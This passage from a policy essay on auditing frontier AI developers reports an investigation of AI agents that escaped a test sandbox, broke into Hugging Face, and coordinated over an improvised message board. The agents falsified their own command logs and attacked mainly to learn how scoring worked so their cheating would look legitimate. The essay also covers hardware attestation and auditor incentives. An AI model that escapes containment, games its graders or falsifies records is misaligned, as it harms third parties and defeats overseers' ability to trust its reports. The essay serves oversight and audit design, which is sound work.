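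The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but "had no editorial control", according to a repost of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR published a conclusion that was unwelcome to all four companies, which is some evidence that the arrangement worked. The access resembled AAL-2, but the study covered one kind of risk over a shorter period than AAL-2 requires.

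In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

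In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in unusual detail the access they had. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At first they had about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had improvised to communicate. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries.

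OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated the share at about 30%.

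For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

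The wider selection changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report based on the first selection would probably have missed this, even if everyone at OpenAI had acted in good faith. The random sample gave the investigators a specific reason to ask for more, and OpenAI deserves credit for providing it.

OpenAI kept a lot of control in other ways. It set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and gave feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. In return, the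 investigators could state at the top of the report whether the cuts had removed anything important. They wrote that the cuts had removed nothing important, except where the report noted it.

The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They needed AI help to cover this much material in the time they had, but an auditor in this position should use another company's model for at least part of the work, if the developer can find a secure way to allow it.

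They also admit that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are this frank, and the pressure they describe would exist even if assessors were unpaid.

### What the investigators added to OpenAI's account

The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's technical report in advance. The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI explained the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of starting the message board, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

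This difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might be enough. That would do little to stop agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work. OpenAI describes attempts to fool the scorer but doesn't present them as the main reason for the break-in.

The reports also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. The statements may refer to different logs, and all the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Still, an auditor can no longer assume that a genuine transcript from a developer's own system is accurate.

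The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been entirely accurate without covering the internal model that did most of the damage.

They also confirmed that agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in each exercise. OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

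For other important facts, outsiders still have only OpenAI's word. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff linked it to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began about two weeks later. OpenAI's admission about the alert is easy to believe because it embarrasses the company, but the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the investigators could not examine whether there had been other warnings.

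### Changing who pays the auditor

A frontier developer that hires an auditor can usually choose a different one next year. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar control over the outside auditors they were required to have measure their emissions. Each plant normally picked and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

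The experiment lasted two years and included 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations. The researchers moved 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies checked the auditors' reports at random.
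- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, which Duflo and colleagues describe as "largely corrupted", auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

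This is strong evidence that the problem lay in the incentives, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But those plants got all the changes at once, so a simple comparison between the two groups can't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get much weaker results.

### What carries over to AI audits

A state could copy central payment fairly easily by charging each large developer a fee and paying auditors from the pool. Illinois's SB 315 instead lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source only at AAL-3 and above, but they call for urgent work on alternatives.

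Randomly assigning auditors is harder when few organisations are qualified. If only three can audit a frontier developer and one has recently advised it, the draw is between the other two, and both may want the developer's cooperation for other research. Random assignment also works only if the developer can't refuse the result. Most assessments of frontier developers are still voluntary, so a company that dislikes the draw can decline the audit.

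The biggest difference is that AI assessors have no agreed standard for measuring most dangerous abilities, which the Forum acknowledges makes their results difficult to compare. A pollution limit is a number, and a second team can measure the same plant's emissions again. With AI, one team might correctly report that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, while another correctly reports 45% because it gave the model more time. If a state paid auditors a bonus for matching a second team's results, they would have a reason to copy the usual method and avoid testing more thoroughly.

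Repeat checks could focus on facts that have one right answer. A second auditor can establish whether the developer ran a test before release, whether the first auditor opened the logs, and whether both examined the same model version. Such checks would have been a good defense against the kind of fraud critics alleged in the Delve affair.

As with false insurance applications, such checks can be infrequent if the penalty is large, like loss of the auditor's licence. But that penalty would be unfair for a disagreement over how dangerous a model is.

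### What a chip can prove

Auditors could avoid some of these judgments if the developer's computers produced evidence that its staff couldn't fake. Hardware attestation is one such method, and Brundage and colleagues include it in AAL-4. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with that key.
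2. When a program loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The auditor sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of a program the auditor has already examined.

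If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded that exact program. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old answer. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights, the auditor can confirm which version of the model the chip loaded.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Someone who extracted the key could sign anything, which is one reason AAL-4 auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. The signature also doesn't show that the program is safe. In July, OpenAI's computers could have produced an accurate attestation that they were running the approved test software while agents inside it were attacking Hugging Face.

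Attestation is also much better at proving that a program ran than at proving that no other program did. Suppose a developer declares 20,000 chips, and all of them return valid signatures for approved software. If the developer has secretly rented another 1,000 chips elsewhere, the signatures are still genuine, but they don't tell the auditor what ran on the undeclared chips.

To support the wider claim, the auditor needs a complete list of chips and an account of what each one did over time. Purchase records, electricity bills and site visits can help with the list. Brundage and colleagues call the second task compute accounting. If the 20,000 declared chips were available all month and the logs account for 95% of their time, the remaining 5% equals 1,000 chips running all month. Much of that may be idle time or repairs, but the auditor can't assume so. Compute accounting could therefore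 rule out a very large secret training run well before it could rule out a small one. Secret use of a finished model could also be hard to rule out, because staff can run the model with far less computing power than it took to train.

### The five test questions

An assessor with inside access can get better evidence than any other party on all five test questions, but some of it still depends on the developer:

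| Test question | What the assessor can examine | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | Hiring and staff records, and interviews with managers | Staff use a tool that nobody has recorded |
| Model and version | Internal usage logs, and signed records from chips | Some models or chips are missing from the list |
| Human review of each output | Review records for outputs the assessor picks | The reviewer approved without reading or understanding |
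| Training on customer data | The training files and the programs that prepared them | The developer withholds some files |
| Incident in the past year | Raw transcripts, security alerts and staff messages | Logs are incomplete or false, or nobody recognised the incident |

For the question about customer data, the assessor can check whether the set of training files is complete if the developer has kept a fingerprint of every file it used, starting before training began.

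Human review remains difficult even with full access. Staff looked into OpenAI's alert on 27 June, so a record of that review would have been accurate. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time. An assessor therefore needs to ask whether staff reviewed an alert, what they decided and why.

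The best way to check for incidents may be to consult records held outside the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. An assessor who searched only OpenAI's list of known incidents on 17 July would have found nothing about it.

### Designing the coming audits

Before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, state officials can learn from the weaknesses of older instruments such as New York City's hiring law, which in practice lets a company decide for itself whether the rule applies. Developers should therefore have to give the auditor a list of all their models above a fixed size, including those that only staff use. The auditor can then choose which models to examine and compare the list with computing records.

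Insurers often find out whether an answer was true only after a loss. Auditors could find out sooner by testing a few important controls every quarter, on unannounced dates. For example, they could pick ten recent security alerts and follow each one from the first warning to the final decision. Developers would also have to keep the logs long enough for these tests, preferably with a copy that neither their engineers nor their AI agents can change.

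AI audits could run short of qualified assessors, as defense procurement did. The Pentagon had few approved assessors for a very large number of contractors, even before it paused the assessment program over its cost. The problem should be smaller for AI because only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit. States could begin with narrow questions that existing auditors can answer well, then add harder ones as more people qualify. They could also accept one another's audits, so the same few experts don't have to repeat the work three times.

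Each public audit report should state who chose the period, who selected the records, who could edit the text, and what the auditor requested but didn't get. Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of this voluntarily, which makes their findings much easier to weigh. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which follows Grossman's reasoning about silence. That conclusion is safer for a frontier developer than for a small deployer, because a frontier developer usually has the staff to find the answer. A regulator should also receive the full report, because the developer could otherwise remove the most important finding by calling it a trade secret.

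A yearly audit isn't enough after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to log cases of AI misbehavior and investigate the worst ones, ideally through independent researchers. A law could define which incidents trigger such an investigation and let the investigators decide what period it covers. The OpenAI investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it didn't include the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

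States could also have each developer answer the audit questions in writing before the auditor arrives, and then publish how many answers were wrong. Defense inspectors planned a similar comparison for contractors' security scores. Insurers and customers, who will never have inside access to these companies, could use the error rate to decide how far to trust unchecked answers.
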